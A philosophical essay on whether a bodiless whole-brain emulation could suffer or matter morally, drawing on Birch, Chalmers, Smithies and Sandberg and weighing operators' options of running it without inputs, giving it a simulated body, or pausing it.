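Outsiders might never find out that an emulation was in distress. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) describes Kate Bainbridge, who developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. The staff presumed she was unconscious and didn't explain her feeding tube. After she recovered, she said she had been frightened and in pain, and wrote, "I wondered why I did not eat." A distressed emulation with no means of acting would be in a similar position, but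 it could never report its distress unless somebody gave it a way to communicate.

### Does a mind without feelings matter?

Chalmers examines the middle condition by imagining "Vulcans", conscious beings who perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They may still want to advance science or help their families. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to shorten a drive by an hour, and wrong to kill five to save one ordinary human.

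On Chalmers's view, an emulation that could think but not feel would matter about as much as a human being. He supports this with an argument about people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as everyone else, it would be odd for losing the last trace of feeling to make such a large difference. If they matter less, people with naturally muted emotions probably matter less than excitable ones, which Chalmers finds monstrous.

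The philosopher Declan Smithies holds that only beings capable of pleasure or displeasure have moral status. In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, he points out that destroying a rainforest to shorten a drive to work would also be monstrous, although nothing is good or bad for a rainforest from its own point of view. So our horror at killing a Vulcan doesn't show that the Vulcan matters for its own sake. He then describes the Blob, a creature that drifts along the sea floor, sees red things and thinks "That is red", but is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. Smithies argues that we can't benefit the Blob by bringing it red things or harm it by destroying it.

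The Blob is a good reason to doubt that every conscious being matters morally. Chalmers is unsure whether creatures that only sense light have moral status, though he thinks conscious thought is probably enough for it. But an emulated person is much more like a Vulcan than a Blob, because it has plans.

### Copied plans and wishes

Suppose the original person had a half-finished novel and a daughter about to get married. The emulation remembers both, and if it can communicate, it asks for time to write and a link to the wedding. Whether refusing would harm it depends on whether it really wants these things.

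Smithies thinks that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of having it, so a being that can't feel pleasure has at most motives that work like desires. Mandelbaum suggests in *Everything and More* that an emulation without feelings might have no motivation and so no desires. It might then be just a calculating machine without beliefs either, since many philosophers define beliefs partly by how they combine with desires to produce action.

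Chalmers replies that wanting and liking are different. Neuroscientists have found that they depend on partly separate brain systems, each of which can operate without the other. A faithful emulation would copy the wanting system, so it might well finish the novel. Smithies could accept this and still deny that finishing it would be good for the emulation, because he thinks only feeling can give a being reasons of its own to act. Chalmers thinks judging a goal to be important also provides a reason, and this seems right for a novelist who no longer enjoys writing a book but still thinks it is important.

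Even on Smithies's view, the emulation may have interests. He borrows Fred Feldman's example of an injured motorcyclist who is numb from an anaesthetic but pleased to have survived. The emulation might be pleased about the wedding in the same way. Seth could object that the motorcyclist's brain, despite the numbness, is still regulating a living body.

Smithies also requires only the capacity to feel, and the emulation keeps the connections that would let it enjoy the wedding if it had a body. Someone wearing earplugs still has the capacity to hear, but a deaf person who might benefit from an implant doesn't have it yet. The emulation is like the person with earplugs if the programmers can restore its bodily signals by changing a setting, but more like the deaf person if they would first have to build the body.

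Some philosophers think a being can matter morally without having any experience. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Ali Ladak's argument that AI systems with complex enough preferences and goals may have moral standing whether or not they are conscious. Qureshi and Wiblin, summarising an interview with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, mention autonomy as another possible basis for moral standing. On such views, the emulation's copied plans could give it moral standing even if Seth is right that it feels nothing.

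Chalmers leans the other way but isn't certain. He says that if he had to destroy either one conscious chicken or a planet of humanlike beings with no experience, he would sacrifice the chicken. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that such a being matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand of them instead of the chicken.

### Precaution under uncertainty

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat emulated animals. He advises assuming that an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, he argues, researchers should treat pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail as cruel too. His suggestions for avoiding pain include giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their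 pain systems (reported in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*).

The principle needs some adjustment when the body is missing. An emulated mouse that receives nothing from its lungs or gut is closer to a mouse whose vagus nerve and spinal cord have been cut than to a healthy one, and few ethics committees would let a researcher do that to an awake animal. By analogy, the emulated mouse should have an anaesthetic or a body. Leaving out its pain systems wouldn't be enough, because breathlessness and fear don't depend only on those systems. Omitting them would also make the emulation less faithful.

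Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, starts from the disagreement between theories. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient, and enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch (2024) explains that it is enough for one reasonable, evidence-based theory to count the system as sentient. This doesn't require the kind of probability estimate used to rank the emulation against the robot.

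Birch proposes a "brainstem rule" for brain organoids. An organoid becomes a candidate for sentience if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. He wrote the rule for living tissue, but a whole-brain emulation that slept and woke would have much more of a brain than any organoid. A theorist who thinks consciousness requires living cells could refuse to extend the rule to emulations, but would then be relying on one contested theory, which Birch designed his method to avoid. He also warns that emulated animal brains could be sentient without seeming intelligent.

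Birch thinks people must consider what precautions would be proportionate for a sentience candidate, though being a candidate doesn't give a system the same rights as a person. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to help decide. He also proposes licences for companies whose work creates even a small risk of artificial sentience, and rules that anticipate advances in the technology.

Seth favours precaution for animals but not for AI. He told Rodriguez that people are biased towards seeing minds in machines that talk, and that we have only so much care to give. The point about bias hardly applies to an emulated mouse, which doesn't talk. The limit on care is a more serious problem, since a data centre could run a million copies of the mouse.

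### Choices for the people in charge

The table compares three things a team could do if it has a faithful human emulation with no body and doesn't know which of the three conditions the emulation is in.

| Choice | If it experiences nothing | If it experiences without feeling | If it is in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it without inputs | Probably harms nobody | Causes no suffering but may frustrate its plans | Prolongs the distress |
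| Connect a simulated body | May start experience, if regulation was all it lacked | Makes both pleasure and pain possible | Probably brings relief |
| Pause it and save its state | Costs little or nothing | Interrupts its thinking | Stops the distress until somebody restarts it |

Running the emulation without inputs is the hardest choice to defend, because it risks severe suffering for the sake of an experiment. If the team had a strong reason to do it, they could keep the runs short and make the emulation ignore the missing signals, because reading them as zeros would produce enormous prediction errors. They could also program the computer to stop if the brainstem's activity began to resemble its activity during suffocation. Such activity wouldn't prove that the emulation was suffering, but it would be a good enough reason to stop.

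A simulated body could make an emulation worse off. An emulation with thoughts but no feelings can't be hungry or in pain, so giving it a stomach and nerves might make it suffer for the first time. A badly tuned body might make it feel constantly faint or sick. But the body might also let it feel pleasure. A cautious team could start with mild needs that the emulation can satisfy itself, connect the body for a minute at a time and ask the emulation how it feels. If the emulation is of a person, the team should also ask that person beforehand which risk they would rather take.

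A pause is the safest short-term choice in all three conditions, because the emulation wouldn't experience the gap. But after a thirty-year pause it would wake to find its daughter old and its novel out of date, and an endless pause is hard to tell apart from death. Gizmodo raises the possibility that emulations have a right to run in real time. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry that laboratories could end up with many flawed emulations and no cure, because if it would be wrong to let a human patient in the same state die, it may be wrong to switch the emulation off. Storing them until somebody can repair them would help only if someone had a duty to come back to them.

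In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) defines someone as vulnerable if they need something that only one other person can provide and that person is free to withhold it. A bodiless emulation depends in this way on its operators for every signal it receives. Chomanski argues that protecting emulations is mainly a job for institutions, and that several competing ones would do it better than a single authority. Competition might help an emulation that could ask to move to another host, but one that can't communicate would need a guardian to ask for it.

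Researchers will probably emulate small animals first, as Sandberg expects. Birch classes nematode worms as a priority for investigation, one level below sentience candidates. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in AI*, sentient AI began to seem a real prospect to Birch when he learned that somebody had loaded a model of a worm's 302 neurons into a Lego robot, which then behaved like a worm. But a nematode has no heart, lungs or brainstem, so emulating one would reveal little about what happens when a human brain stops receiving signals from the heart.

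Birch counts adult insects as candidates for sentience, so a faithful fly emulation would already call for precautions. A larval zebrafish may be the smallest useful stand-in for a human, because it has a heart, a vagus nerve and a hypothalamus but only about 100,000 neurons. Birch counts all adult vertebrates as candidates and recommends more research on larvae. A team could cut the emulated larva's vagus nerve and see whether its brainstem settled down or kept responding as if the fish were short of oxygen. If the response lasted for hours, the team would have a strong reason not to do the same to an emulated mouse or person.
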